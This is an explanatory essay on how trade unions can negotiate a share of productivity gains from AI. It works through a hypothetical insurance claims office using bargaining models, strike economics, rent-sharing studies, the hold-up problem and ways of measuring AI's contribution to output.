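# How Unions Can Negotiate a Share of the Productivity Gains from AI

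## What collective bargaining is and where AI gains can go

Collective bargaining is negotiation between a trade union and an employer, or a group of employers, over pay and working conditions. A trade union is an organisation workers form to deal with their employer as a group. If the two sides reach a deal, they sign a collective agreement, a contract that binds them both, usually for a few years. Pay is nearly always the main subject, but agreements also cover hours, pensions, dismissals and sometimes what the employer may do with artificial intelligence (AI).

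When AI lets the same workforce produce more, or a smaller one produce as much as before, there is extra money to divide. The owners who paid for the technology, the customers, the company that supplies the AI and the workers who use it all have a reasonable claim to some of it. *Collective Bargaining* (2015), a guide for governments from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), presents bargaining inside a company as a way for workers to gain a fair share of higher productivity. The two sides in the negotiation decide what counts as fair.

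A hypothetical insurance claims office employs 1,000 people at $60,000 a year each. If one agreement covers all their jobs, those jobs form a bargaining unit. The agreement normally applies to everyone who holds one of those jobs, whether or not they belong to the union. It also overrides individual employment contracts, except where a worker's own terms are better. Units vary in size. A contract at a Washington bookshop covers seven people, and one for mechanics at United Airlines would cover more than 11,000. In some countries a single agreement sets terms for a whole industry.

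### How a negotiation runs

SAG-AFTRA, the US union of film and television performers, negotiated a new contract with the studios and streaming services in 2026. The talks went smoothly enough to show the usual order of events. The union began in 2025 with meetings at which members described what they needed. The meetings produced "a very long list of proposals", according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Sean Astin, the union's president, wanted the studios to give a sound reason for every proposal they refused.

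The two teams then trade proposals and counterproposals, often settling the contract one article at a time. The University of California's *Contract Negotiation Process* describes these steps from the employer's side. A union can also request company information to check what the employer tells it, for example about how a proposal would affect profit. The UFCW, a North American union of food and retail workers, calls such requests an ordinary part of the process. At the claims office, the union would use one to learn what the AI saves.

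US law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other "mandatory subjects", but it does not require either side to concede anything. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces labour law in most of the US private sector. According to its *Employer union rights and obligations*, employers need not bargain over some operational decisions but must still bargain over their effects on workers. So the claims office might be free to buy an AI system without the union's consent and still have to negotiate over what happens to its staff.

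Many deals come from trading concessions. The studios wanted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, for stability, and SAG-AFTRA agreed only after they had made the extra year worthwhile for its members.

If talks stall, the two sides can call in a mediator, a neutral person who helps them find common ground but has no power to decide. In the United States, a government agency called the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) provides mediators. FMCS's *Fast Facts* (2026) reports that it had 60 mediators in the 2026 fiscal year and that they handled 2,501 bargaining sessions by 17 July. This help is not guaranteed. A 2025 policy left the service with six mediators and limited most of its bargaining work to units of at least 1,000 workers, a minimum the claims office would barely meet. Proskauer's *SDNY judge says no to FMCS mediation cuts* reports that a federal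 judge ruled against the policy on 30 December 2025.

If mediation also fails, the talks may reach an impasse, or deadlock. The employer may then impose terms it has already offered the union, as the NLRB's *Collective bargaining rights* explains. The union can work under those terms while it presses for more talks, or it can strike.

Most negotiations aim for a tentative agreement, which the negotiators accept but the members must still approve, or ratify. Rebecca Givan, a labour scholar, points out in Rutgers' *How important is a "ratification vote" in union contracts?* that members are mostly absent from the bargaining table, so the vote is their chance to judge whether the team could have done better. SAG-AFTRA's members ratified their contract on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% in favour. But only about 19% of eligible voters took part, according to Dalton (2026) in *Actors' union approves 4-year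 contract with studios and streamers*, so the result is weak evidence of how most performers felt.

Union members sometimes reject a contract their leaders have negotiated. In July 2026 the Teamsters announced an agreement in principle for United Airlines mechanics, which DeGraw (2026) presented as a triumph in *Teamsters Land Industry-Leading Deal at United Airlines*. In September the mechanics rejected the contract, with 53% voting against it, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *United Airlines maintenance technicians vote to reject Teamsters-backed contract* (2026). A union leader therefore has to find terms that both the employer and a majority of the members will accept.

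A recent settlement closer to the claims office covers 3,000 workers, including call-centre staff, whom the United Steelworkers represent at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company. St. Pierre (2026), in *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS*, reports that the negotiators reached a tentative agreement on 20 October 2026. The union then sent out the details, held online meetings and, by 2 November, announced an 83% vote in favour. Wages will rise by 12.25% over four years and nine months, or roughly 2.5% a year. None of the terms the union announced ties pay to productivity. The contract runs to the end of 2031, so if AI makes these workers much more productive in 2029, the agreed raises will stay the same unless both sides consent to a change.

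### Strikes and arbitration

A strike is a collective refusal to work. The strikers lose pay and the employer loses output, and each side hopes the other will give way first. In a lockout, management keeps the workers out until they accept its terms.

The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* sets out the limits on striking in the United States. An employer cannot fire workers for striking over pay, but it can hire permanent replacements, and strikers who have been replaced may have to wait for a vacancy. Workers who strike over an employer's unfair labour practice get their jobs back when the strike ends, barring serious misconduct. Most agreements also contain a no-strike clause, and an employer may fire workers who break it. The clause lapses when the agreement expires, while most other terms carry on. A union's threat to strike is therefore strongest around expiry and gives it the least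 leverage over AI systems introduced mid-contract.

In 2025, 30 major work stoppages began in the United States, compared with a yearly average of 17.8 since 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026). They idled 306,800 workers, but only 74,000 of those were in private industry, where the claims office would be. A stoppage counts as major if it involves at least 1,000 workers and lasts at least one shift. The bureau counts strikes and lockouts together, but the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* notes that lockouts are rare.

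In arbitration, an outsider hears both sides and issues a decision, which is usually binding. Unlike a strike, which ends when the two sides agree, arbitration can end a dispute while they still disagree. The ILO distinguishes disputes over what a new agreement should contain, called interest disputes, from disputes over what an existing agreement means, called rights disputes. If the claims office and its union asked an arbitrator to divide the AI gain between them, that would be an interest dispute. A disagreement over whether the office had correctly calculated a bonus they had already agreed on would be a rights dispute.

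The ILO holds that interest disputes should go to arbitration only if both sides agree. Some laws impose it anyway. US law requires contract disputes between the Postal Service and its unions to go to arbitration boards, as FMCS's *2027 Congressional Budget* (2026) describes. Arbitration spares both sides a work stoppage, but they give up control over the result.

### Value added, productivity and labour share

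Value added is a firm's revenue minus the cost of everything it buys in, such as rent, electricity and software. The firm divides this money between pay and profit. The claims office has value added of $70m a year, of which $60m goes to pay and $10m to profit. The owners must cover interest, tax and new investment from the profit. Each worker's next-best option, such as a job elsewhere, is worth $50,000 a year. The formula that economists use for bargaining starts from this fallback.

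Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The office could measure it as claims per hour or, more roughly, as value added per worker, which is $70,000. The labour share is the fraction of value added that workers receive, here $60,000 of the $70,000, or 86%.

The office then brings in AI, and the same 1,000 people generate $82m. Value added per worker rises by 17%, to $82,000. If wages stay the same, the labour share falls to 73%. To keep it at 86%, the office would have to raise pay by 17% too, to about $70,300 a head, and profit would also grow by 17%, to $11.7m. Keeping the labour share constant is a useful benchmark, but neither law nor economics makes it the correct split.

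In the US nonfarm business sector, the labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.1%, while hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. AI may account for some of this, but the figures don't separate its effect on productivity from those of investment, management and how fully firms use their capacity. Worldwide, the ILO found that labour income grew by 53%, five percentage points less than productivity, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024).

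### Five places for the extra $12m

The AI adds $12m a year at the claims office, or $12,000 per worker. It can end up in five places:

- Wages can rise. Each $1m that goes into pay gives every worker another $1,000 a year, and the whole $12m would mean a 20% raise.
- Profit can rise, from $10m to as much as $22m. The owners can argue that they paid for the system and would have carried the loss if it had failed.
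- Prices can fall. The insurers that use the office may insist on lower fees, especially once rival offices have the same AI, and some of the saving may reach their policyholders. The Japan Productivity Center, a body on which unions and employers both sit, holds that labour, management and consumers should all share in the fruits of productivity, according to the ILO.
- The AI supplier can charge more. The $82m is what remains after the office has paid its current AI bill, so a higher price at the next renewal would come straight out of it.
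- Hours or jobs can shrink, if the office uses the AI to do the same work in less time. Americans have seen little of this gain as shorter hours: the average private-sector week has stayed at around 34 hours for three years while output per hour has risen, as Indeed Hiring Lab found.

A union bargains with the employer and has no contract with the insurers or the AI supplier, so money that goes to them is already unavailable when talks begin.

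### More output or fewer jobs

Whether AI raises output or removes jobs depends largely on whether the employer can sell more. If insurers send the claims office more work, it needs all its staff and earns the full $82m. If the number of claims is fixed, the same AI lets the office earn its old $70m with about 15% less labour. It could cut 146 of its 1,000 jobs, or keep everyone and shorten a 40-hour week to about 34 hours. The table compares these cases, assuming for simplicity that value added is proportional to hours worked and that annual pay per worker stays at $60,000.

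| Case | Workers | Value added | Pay | Profit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $70m | $60m | $10m | 86% |
| AI, more output | 1,000 | $82m | $60m | $22m | 73% |
| AI, same output, fewer jobs | 854 | $70m | $51.2m | $18.8m | 73% |
| AI, same output, 34-hour week | 1,000 | $70m | $60m | $10m | 86% |

The labour share is 73% both when the office grows and when it sheds 146 people, so a union cannot tell from that figure alone what has happened to its members. Job cuts still leave a gain for somebody to receive, and the $8.8m in saved wages goes at first to the owners.

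When output grows, the employer needs the whole workforce and the union bargains mostly over pay. When the employer cuts jobs, some members stand to lose their livelihoods while others don't, and bargaining shifts to job guarantees, severance pay, retraining and shorter hours. If all 146 people moved immediately to their next-best option, they would each lose $10,000 a year, or about $1.5m a year in total. The saving would cover that loss several times over, but the employer has no automatic reason to share it.

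Employers are considering both kinds of AI use. Dan Schulman, chief executive of the US telecoms company Verizon, expects AI to automate much of its customer service, according to Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer service* (2026). The seven bookshop workers in Washington have a contract clause under which AI may enhance their work but may not replace or displace human labour, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. Such a clause protects jobs but does not by itself give the workers any of the money AI brings in by making them more productive.

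The union at the claims office needs to know how much of the $12m it can win for workers in a contract without a work stoppage, and in what circumstances the attempt would fail.

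## Why an employer would share gains without a strike

The union can win part of the $12m because the claims office needs its staff to earn that money, and the staff could not earn as much elsewhere. There is therefore a range of pay that both sides prefer to no deal, and they bargain over where in that range pay ends up. Before the AI, the range ran from $50,000, the least workers would accept, to $70,000, the most the office could pay without making a loss. The AI raises the top to $82,000.

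### The Nash bargain

Economists usually approach this with a model that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Each side has a fallback, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. Subtract the two fallbacks from what the office and its workers earn jointly, and the remainder is the surplus. In the model, each side receives its fallback plus a fraction of the surplus. The workers' fraction is their bargaining share, which economists write as β, and the employer keeps the rest:

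w = w₀ + β(R − w₀N − d) / N

Here w is annual pay, w₀ is the workers' fallback, R is revenue minus non-labour costs, N is the number of workers and d is the profit the employer would make without an agreement.

Card, Devicienti and Maida (2013), in *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages*, a study of Italian firms, derive a version of this formula from a maximisation. Out of all possible pay levels, the two sides settle on the one that gives the largest value of

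[(w − w₀)N]^β × [R − wN − d]^(1−β)

The left-hand bracket is the workers' gain from a deal, and the right-hand bracket is the employer's. Pay at either end of the range makes one bracket zero, and therefore the product zero, so the model gives both sides something whenever β is between 0 and 1. The product is largest when the ratio of the workers' gain to the employer's is β to 1 − β.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the office would earn nothing without its staff, so d is zero. Before the AI, the surplus is $70m minus the $50m that the 1,000 workers could earn elsewhere, or $20m. Half of that is $10,000 per worker, which brings pay to $60,000. With the AI, the surplus is $32m and half of it is $16,000 per worker, so pay rises to $66,000. Workers receive $6m of the $12m gain, and profit rises from $10m to $16m. The labour share still falls from 86% to about 80%, because workers' share of the gain is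 only half.

Pay also depends on what each side could do without the other. If the workers' next-best job paid $1,000 less, perhaps because AI had weakened demand for claims handlers elsewhere, pay would fall by $500. If the office could make $12m a year by sending its claims to a contractor that uses the same AI, d would be $12m, the surplus would return to $20m, and pay would stay at $60,000. AI helps workers in this bargain only if it adds more to what the office earns with them than to what it could earn without them.

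The model takes β as given. To explain why it might be 0.5 rather than 0.2, we have to look at what each side would lose while there was no deal.

### How the threat of a strike shapes the terms

Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) held that most union power comes from the threat of a strike. *Strike Costs, Ability to Win and the Determination of Wage Settlements* (2016) credits the British economist John Hicks with arguing in 1932 that the terms of a peaceful settlement depend on what a strike would have cost.

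Hicks drew this as a curve, which Pantsios and Polachek (2017) describe. It starts at the pay the employer would offer if there were no union. It rises with the length of the strike the employer expects, because a longer strike would cost the firm more profit and the employer will pay more to avoid it. Eventually it flattens, since beyond some point higher pay would threaten the firm's survival. The union's curve slopes down, because the longer its members expect to go without pay, the lower the pay they will accept. The two curves cross at the best terms a skilled union negotiator could get.

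A one-month strike at the claims office would destroy about $6.8m of value added. At pay of $66,000, each worker would lose $5,500, and the owners would lose $1.3m of profit, or more if the rent and the AI bill kept running. If both sides can foresee that the strike would end at $66,000, they can sign for $66,000 today and save the $6.8m. Hicks's paradox is that if both sides know how a strike would end, they have no reason to hold one. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) recounts that Hicks therefore put most strikes down to "faulty negotiation".

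The possibility of a strike therefore affects talks that end without one. Sometimes this is obvious, as when the electronics company Samsung settled with its union under a strike deadline. More often there is no deadline, and the employer offers more than it would have offered a workforce that could not stop work. For the same reason, workers get worse terms when a strike would hurt the employer less. If the AI could process half the claims while the staff were out, the office would concede less, even if the union never called a strike.

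### Why strikes still happen

Most economists who have tried to resolve the paradox point to private information. Suppose only the office knows whether the AI has raised value added to $82m or to $74m. An even split of the surplus would put pay at $66,000 if the gain is large and $62,000 if it is small, so the office would like the union to think the gain is small. The union can test whether it is by demanding $66,000 in a one-year contract and refusing to accept $62,000 until it has been on strike for 11 weeks.

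An office with $82m of value added does better to pay at once, because it makes $16m that way and about $15.8m if it sits through the strike and then pays the $62,000 salary for the remaining 41 weeks. An office with only $74m would make $8m by giving in and about $9.5m by holding out, so it takes the strike, which convinces the union that the gain is small. The strike costs almost $16m in lost value added, in a dispute over $4m of pay.

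A strike looks like a very expensive way to learn what a firm could show in its accounts, an objection Chun and colleagues raise themselves. The least profitable firms would gain by opening their books, and any firm that then kept its books closed would look as if it had something to hide. They also think a union may already have a fair idea of profits from what its members see at work. But accounts leave room for doubt about a firm's true profits, and AI adds to that doubt, since an employer can attribute a good year to better prices or new customers rather than to AI.

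The evidence for the theory is mixed. If strikes reveal low profits, longer strikes should end in lower pay. In *Strikes, Wages and Private Information*, McConnell (1987) found that they did, but the difference was small, with real pay only 3% lower after a strike of 100 days. In *Strikes and Wages*, David Card found no systematic relation between pay and strikes in a large sample of collective agreements.

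Other explanations probably account for part of the strike record. In Ashenfelter and Johnson's model, members expect more than their leaders know they can get. The leaders allow a strike because they would lose their standing if they signed too early, and lost pay lowers members' expectations until the leaders can safely sign. The United mechanics who voted down their leaders' deal in 2026 showed that members and leaders can be this far apart. Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, proved that even rational, fully informed parties can go through several rounds of strikes before they agree.

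In the models that Chun and colleagues survey, a union that has never struck may do so once to build a reputation for being willing to strike, so such strikes are most likely early in a bargaining relationship. A strike could also be more likely over the first contract to divide an AI gain, because both sides will expect later contracts to start from its terms.

### Whether strikes have raised US pay

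If the threat of a strike is worth something, actual strikes should sometimes bring gains. *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2024) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same American families over many years, to track strikers' pay. Strikers gained 5% to 10% before the 1980s but nothing afterwards. Other surveys and the texts of collective agreements also showed no gains in pay, hours or benefits. The number of American workers taking part in strikes fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000.

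Massenkoff and Wilmers blame broad changes in the labour market and a worsening of labour relations, evident in 1981 when the federal government replaced striking air traffic controllers. Private employers could legally do the same. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* finds that unions in the 1980s struck less where the risk of replacement was higher. A ban on replacements would have raised the frequency of strikes during 1982–1989 by an estimated three percentage points, or 30%.

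The threat of a strike may still have value even if strikers are found to gain nothing. Unions may now strike mainly to resist cuts, in which case unchanged pay could be a success. And by Hicks's reasoning, a threat that works prevents the strike, so studies of strikes would miss it. But *The Impact of Post-PATCO Labor Relations on U.S. Union Wages* finds that the pay of union members in general grew markedly more slowly from 1981, after allowing for other influences. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession and more foreign competition, so the air traffic controllers' defeat may have marked the start of this slowdown more than caused it.

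Unions also strike less when jobs are scarce. *Assessing the Political Aspects of Full Employment* (Petach, 2024) compared US states from 1993 to 2023 and estimated that one extra percentage point of unemployment cuts the number of large work stoppages by about 14%.

Recent strike counts are little more encouraging for unions. *Strikes Are Down, but Workers Are Rediscovering Their Power* (Jacobin, 2026), by the researchers who run the Labor Action Tracker, a database of every US strike, reports that activity rose in 2022 and 2023, dropped sharply in 2024 and stayed low in 2025. The official count of major stoppages suggested more activity in 2025, but the Economic Policy Institute notes that 17 of the 30 were in the public sector. Managers of a private claims office therefore have reason to think a strike is unlikely, so their employees' union has reason to look for other ways to make delay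 expensive.

### Leverage short of a strike

The most direct of these is the union's consent. Suppose the current contract requires a second handler to check every large claim. The AI could do the check, but the office cannot drop the rule while the contract runs unless the union agrees. Each month without agreement costs the office up to $1m, a twelfth of the annual gain, so it has a reason to pay for a quick agreement. A union whose contract has no such rules lacks this leverage.

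Workers also know things about the AI that its buyers do not. Claims handlers see which documents the system misreads and which customers it angers, and they can report the problems or let them pass. Suppose value added would be $76m if staff only followed instructions and $82m if they helped willingly. With the gains split evenly, the office makes $13m in the first case and $16m in the second, after paying every worker $3,000 more. An employer who understands this may offer workers a share before they demand one.

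Some evidence suggests that unions can help with adoption. IZA World of Labor's *Unions and investment in intangible capital*, a review of research, reports that unions in Britain and Norway appear to have encouraged product innovation by giving workers a say, which made new ideas cheaper to adopt. But that research concerns new products, and workers may be less helpful when the innovation could replace them.

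While talks continue under the terms of an expired contract, staff can also work to rule, doing only what the contract requires. This does the employer some harm, and workers lose much less than they would in a strike. In a model by Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy that Chun and colleagues describe, a union chooses this tactic unless inflation has reduced the value of the old pay or its members could easily find other income during a strike. An AI project that depends on staff to test the system and correct its mistakes would be particularly vulnerable to this tactic.

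The legal duty to bargain slows employers down and gives unions information. An American employer that changes pay or conditions without bargaining risks an order to restore the old terms, which could be difficult once AI is built into every step of the work. But the employer can still impose its last offer at an impasse, so the duty discourages haste without determining the size of the workers' share.

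Where the parties must go to arbitration, the expected award affects bargaining the way an expected strike otherwise would. If both sides think an arbitrator would set pay at $66,000, neither has much reason to settle far from that figure. This can help a union too weak to strike. But arbitrators often look at what comparable employers pay, so if no other claims office has yet shared its gains from AI, the award may not include a share either.

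Finally, staff can leave. An employer that would struggle to replace them may raise pay to keep them, with or without a union.

### How much of a firm's gain has reached pay

Economists call the sharing of a firm's surplus with its workers rent sharing, and they have measured it for decades. Profitable firms may pay more for unrelated reasons, such as hiring better workers, so the more convincing studies use an event that makes some firms richer than otherwise similar ones.

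*The Creation and Capture of Rents* (Van Reenen, 1996) linked the major innovations that British companies made between 1945 and 1983 to the companies' accounts and share prices. Innovating firms went on to pay more, and a 10% rise in surplus per worker raised average pay by about 2.9%. When a rival innovated, pay tended to fall. That should worry the union at the claims office, because its employer bought the AI from a supplier that will sell it to other offices too, and competition between them may soon turn the gains into lower prices.

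Card and colleagues found a much smaller response in the Veneto region of Italy, where a 10% rise in surplus per worker raised pay by roughly 0.4%. They followed individual workers in the same job, which removes the effect of hiring better people, and used industry revenues in other Italian regions to separate changes in demand from other influences on a firm's profits. The response was bigger at large firms, firms with more power over prices, and firms more likely to have their own union contract.

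These percentages do not translate directly into a bargaining share, because the dollar amounts depend on how large the surplus is relative to pay. Estimates based on value added are easier to apply. A 2018 research survey by David Card, Ana Rute Cardoso and colleagues found that a 10% rise in value added per worker typically raises pay by 0.5% to 1.5%. At those rates, the 17% rise at the claims office would give each worker about $500 to $1,500 of the extra $12,000.

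*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed estimates for the United States. It links patent applications filed between roughly 2001 and 2011 to the tax records of the firms and their workers. The paper compares firms whose first application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose first application it initially rejected, within the same technology and year. The two groups had looked alike beforehand. Because most patents are worth little, the paper concentrates on the fifth of applications with the highest predicted value.

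For those firms, an allowed patent raised the surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker per year. Pay rose by about $3,700, and a more formal estimate put the workers' share at 29 cents of each added dollar. Workers already at the firm when it applied for the patent gained about $7,800 a year, or 61 cents of each dollar (48 cents if the inventors are left out), while the pay of new hires did not change.

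The explanation in Kline and colleagues' study does not depend on a union. Experienced staff were expensive to replace, so the firms raised their pay to keep them. Fewer of them left after a patent, especially among the better paid. Kline and colleagues estimate that replacing an experienced worker cost about as much as a new hire earns in a year. If that held at the claims office and a new hire earned $60,000, losing 100 experienced people would cost $6m, half of what the AI brings in each year. The cost would probably be lower, though, because the median firm in the study had 17 employees and did specialised work, whereas a claims office can train newcomers, and AI may shorten the training.

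The table shows what each worker at the claims office would receive if these results carried over.

| Basis | Share of the extra $12,000 | New pay |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in the 2018 survey | 4% to 13% | $60,500 to $61,500 |
| Kline and colleagues, all workers | 29% | $63,500 |
| Kline and colleagues, existing staff except inventors | 48% | $65,800 |
| Nash model, β = 0.5 | 50% | $66,000 |
| Kline and colleagues, existing staff | 61% | $67,300 |

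The even split is therefore optimistic by the standard of most studies, though established staff at some firms have won as much. A patent also protects a firm's gain from competitors for years, unlike a subscription to an AI system. The patent gains went mostly to men and to the better-paid half of the workforce. A union could ask for a larger share and spread it more evenly than the firms did.

### The hold-up problem

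A serious objection from employers is that if they expect to lose part of every gain, they will invest less, so there will be less to share. The risk is greatest when they must spend the money before pay talks begin and cannot get it back, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Suppose the claims office must also clean up old records and rebuild its software, at a cost of $7m a year when spread over the life of the AI system. The system's $12m annual gain would still exceed this cost by $5m. But the office cannot recover the money once it is spent, with or without a union deal. The cost therefore lowers the employer's profit and its fallback equally in the Nash formula, and cancels out of the surplus. The union then bargains for half of the full $12m, leaving the office $6m to cover a cost of $7m. An employer that foresaw this would not buy the system, and pay would stay at $60,000.

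Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, proved in general that any union power lowers investment when contracts do not bind. The firm behaves as if its equipment cost more than the purchase price, and the stronger the union, the larger the extra cost. Shareholders lose, and beyond a certain level of power the union does worse too, because it has a large share of a business that has stopped investing, so it also has reason to worry about hold-up.

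US evidence broadly supports the objection. One study in the IZA World of Labor review compared firms where unions narrowly won a vote to represent workers with firms where they narrowly lost, so chance largely decided which firms had a union. After a union win, firms obtained 8.7% fewer patents, and their patents received 12.5% fewer citations. Earlier US studies also found that unions reduced research spending, often by a lot. *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?* (Palagashvili and Sharfuddin, 2025), a review from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, concludes that US unions have won short-run pay gains, often at the expense of investment, productivity and job growth.

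Results elsewhere vary more. In Britain, the link between unions and low research spending disappears once researchers allow for firms' age and industry. In Germany, earlier studies found that neither unions nor works councils, which represent staff inside a firm, had a significant effect on physical investment. However, *Sunk capital, unions and the hold-up problem* (Cardullo, Conti and Sulis, 2015) found that across 11 rich countries from 1980 to 2000, wider union coverage went with lower investment, especially in industries whose equipment is hard to resell. This is the pattern one would expect if hold-up were the cause.

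Card and colleagues looked for hold-up in wages in Veneto. If workers capture the returns on money already spent, their pay should not reflect the full cost of the firm's equipment. But firms and workers appeared to split what was left after deducting the full cost of capital, about 10% a year, though the estimates were not precise enough to exclude some hold-up. In the 2010 version of the paper, they suggest that workers accept lower pay early on in return for the gains they will capture later.

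This research measures patents and research budgets, which reflect invention rather than the purchase of AI. A claims office that rents its AI by the month can cancel if talks go badly, but it would find it harder to recover what it spent on records, software and training. Hold-up should therefore matter most for employers who build AI deeply into their work.

### How long contracts reduce the problem

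A union can ease the employer's fear by agreeing to fix the split in the contract before the employer buys the system, so that the union cannot demand more once the money is spent. At the claims office, the two sides could agree to deduct the $7m first and split the remaining $5m equally. Pay would rise by $2,500, much less than the $6,000 in the simple example, but the office would still gain $2.5m and so would go ahead with the purchase. In theory, a union that bargains over investment and pay together has no reason to hold investment down, however strong it is.

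IZA World of Labor reports that unions harm investment much less in countries that forbid strikes while an agreement is in force or that require arbitration. A union that deals with the same employer for decades also has something to lose by demanding too much. Members close to retirement may care less about the long term than shareholders do, and may vote for more money now.

Long contracts also have a drawback for workers. The TELUS deal, with its fixed raises, would protect the company's investment in AI very well but give workers none of the proceeds. A union that wants both the investment and a share of the proceeds has to write the sharing rule into the contract before anyone knows how large the gain will be, and the office has to trust the figures the rule uses.

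## Measuring the gain and seeing who receives it now

The claims office's $12m gain is what remains after it has paid for its AI. The gain is larger before those costs and may shrink if the office has to cut its prices, so the union has to know which figure it is bargaining over. If the surplus is split evenly, each $1m added to or removed from it changes pay by $500 per worker.

### From the gross gain to the net gain

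The calculation starts from a baseline period before the office began using AI. Suppose the office settled 900,000 claims in the baseline year for a fee of $100 each, bringing in $90m. It spent $20m on rent, software and other bought-in items, leaving $70m of value added. Its 1,000 staff worked 1,800 hours each, or two hours per claim. With AI, the same staff settle 1,050,000 claims in the same hours. Output per hour rises by 17% and revenue by $15m.

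That $15m is the gross gain. Licences and computing for the AI cost $3m a year, so the net gain is $12m and value added reaches $82m. Then rival offices buy the same system and the insurers press for lower fees. If the office gives up $4m a year, or a little under $4 per claim, it keeps $8m of the gain. The pay formula, with a fallback of $50,000 and a bargaining share of 0.5, now gives:

w = $50,000 + 0.5 × ($78m − $50m) / 1,000 = $64,000

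| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and lower fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 900,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Claims per hour of work | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Revenue | $90m | $105m | $101m |
| AI licences and computing | none | $3m | $3m |
| Other bought-in costs | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Value added | $70m | $82m | $78m |
| Pay per worker | $60,000 | $66,000 | $64,000 |
| Profit | $10m | $16m | $14m |

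The staff are as productive after the fee cut as before. If their pay followed claims per hour, the office would owe them a share of money the insurers now have. So the employer has a good case for using value added, which counts only what the office keeps. The union can reply that value added also falls when managers sign an expensive lease, a decision in which claims handlers have no say.

A count of claims has to allow for quality. Suppose the office had to reopen 4% of its claims before the AI and 6% afterwards. Leaving those out, it settled 864,000 claims in the baseline year and 987,000 with the AI, a rise of 14% rather than the 17% in the raw count.

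The mix of work matters too, because AI often takes the easy cases. Suppose 60% of claims are simple and take an hour, and the rest take three and a half hours. If the AI settles half of the simple ones, the office needs 15% less labour per claim. But the claims that reach a handler now take 2.4 hours on average instead of two, so an employer that counted only those claims could argue that the handlers had become slower. A fairer measure counts every claim the office settles and weights each type by the time it took in the baseline year.

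Claim volume can also mislead, because storms and floods bring claims in bursts. Staff who had time to spare in a quiet year will settle more in a busy one without help from software. A baseline of two or three years reduces this problem.

### How much of the gain to credit to the AI

Output at the claims office might have grown anyway. If claims per hour had been rising by 2% a year and the baseline is two years old, the same staff would have settled about 936,000 claims without the AI. The gross gain from AI would then be $11.4m instead of $15m, and an even split would give each worker about $1,800 less. The union might propose a baseline year when a software failure limited the office to 870,000 claims, which would raise the gross gain to $18m.

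Isolating AI's effect on productivity is difficult even with large samples. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of more than 12,000 European and American firms from 2019 to 2024. Among European firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year, those that used AI had about 16% higher sales per employee. The gap fell to 3% when the researchers allowed for differences in assets, profitability, debt and investment.

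Even that gap could reflect the kind of firm that buys AI. So they matched each European firm with five similar American firms and, as a stand-in for the European firm's own choice, used whether most of those five had adopted AI. This put the gain at 4.1%, or 3.4% when measured by value added. The estimate still needs some caution because they matched firms on traits such as whether a firm innovates and whether it formally monitors its performance, and firms with those traits may well be more productive with or without AI.

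The gain from AI also depends on a firm's other spending. In the same study, each extra 1% of assets that a firm invested in training raised the productivity gain from AI by 5.9 percentage points, and the same investment in software and data raised it by 2.4 points. This makes it impossible to say exactly how much the AI contributed. Suppose the AI alone would have brought the claims office $8m and a training programme alone $2m, but together they brought in $15m. The AI added $13m if the training came first and $8m if the AI came first, and no accounting rule can determine which figure is right.

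Costs are also open to argument. If the office spends $6m on new computers, it can charge $3m a year against the gain by writing them off over two years, or $1m a year over six. If a sister company supplies the AI, the group can set whatever licence fee it likes and take the profit there. The union, by contrast, may be tempted to leave out costs such as the hours staff spend checking the AI's work, which can be considerable. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots. Of the new AI-related tasks they described, 35% involved reviewing the AI's output or making sure its use was ethical and followed the rules.

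The union can avoid much of this argument by bargaining over the office's whole value added, whatever caused it to rise. The Nash formula works this way, since it depends only on the size of the surplus. The employer will object that workers would then share in the return on every investment the owners make, which brings back the hold-up problem. Deducting a reasonable cost of capital first would partly answer this objection. If the contract pays out only on gains from AI, the two sides have to agree on how to measure AI's contribution. They will find that easier before the system is switched on, when neither knows which side a given method will favour.

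### What the union can find out

In the United States, an employer's duty to bargain in good faith includes giving the union the information it needs for bargaining. The law presumes that information about members' pay, hours and working conditions is relevant, which should cover hours worked and claims settled per handler. The union has to explain why it needs other information, such as the AI supplier's invoices or the fees that insurers pay, and a proposal to tie pay to productivity gives it an obvious reason.

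Profits are harder to see. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), the Supreme Court held that an employer that says it cannot afford a raise may have to prove it. An employer that says only that a raise would make it less competitive does not have to disclose all its financial records, although it may have to produce the figures behind specific claims. Careful employers therefore avoid saying they cannot afford a raise.

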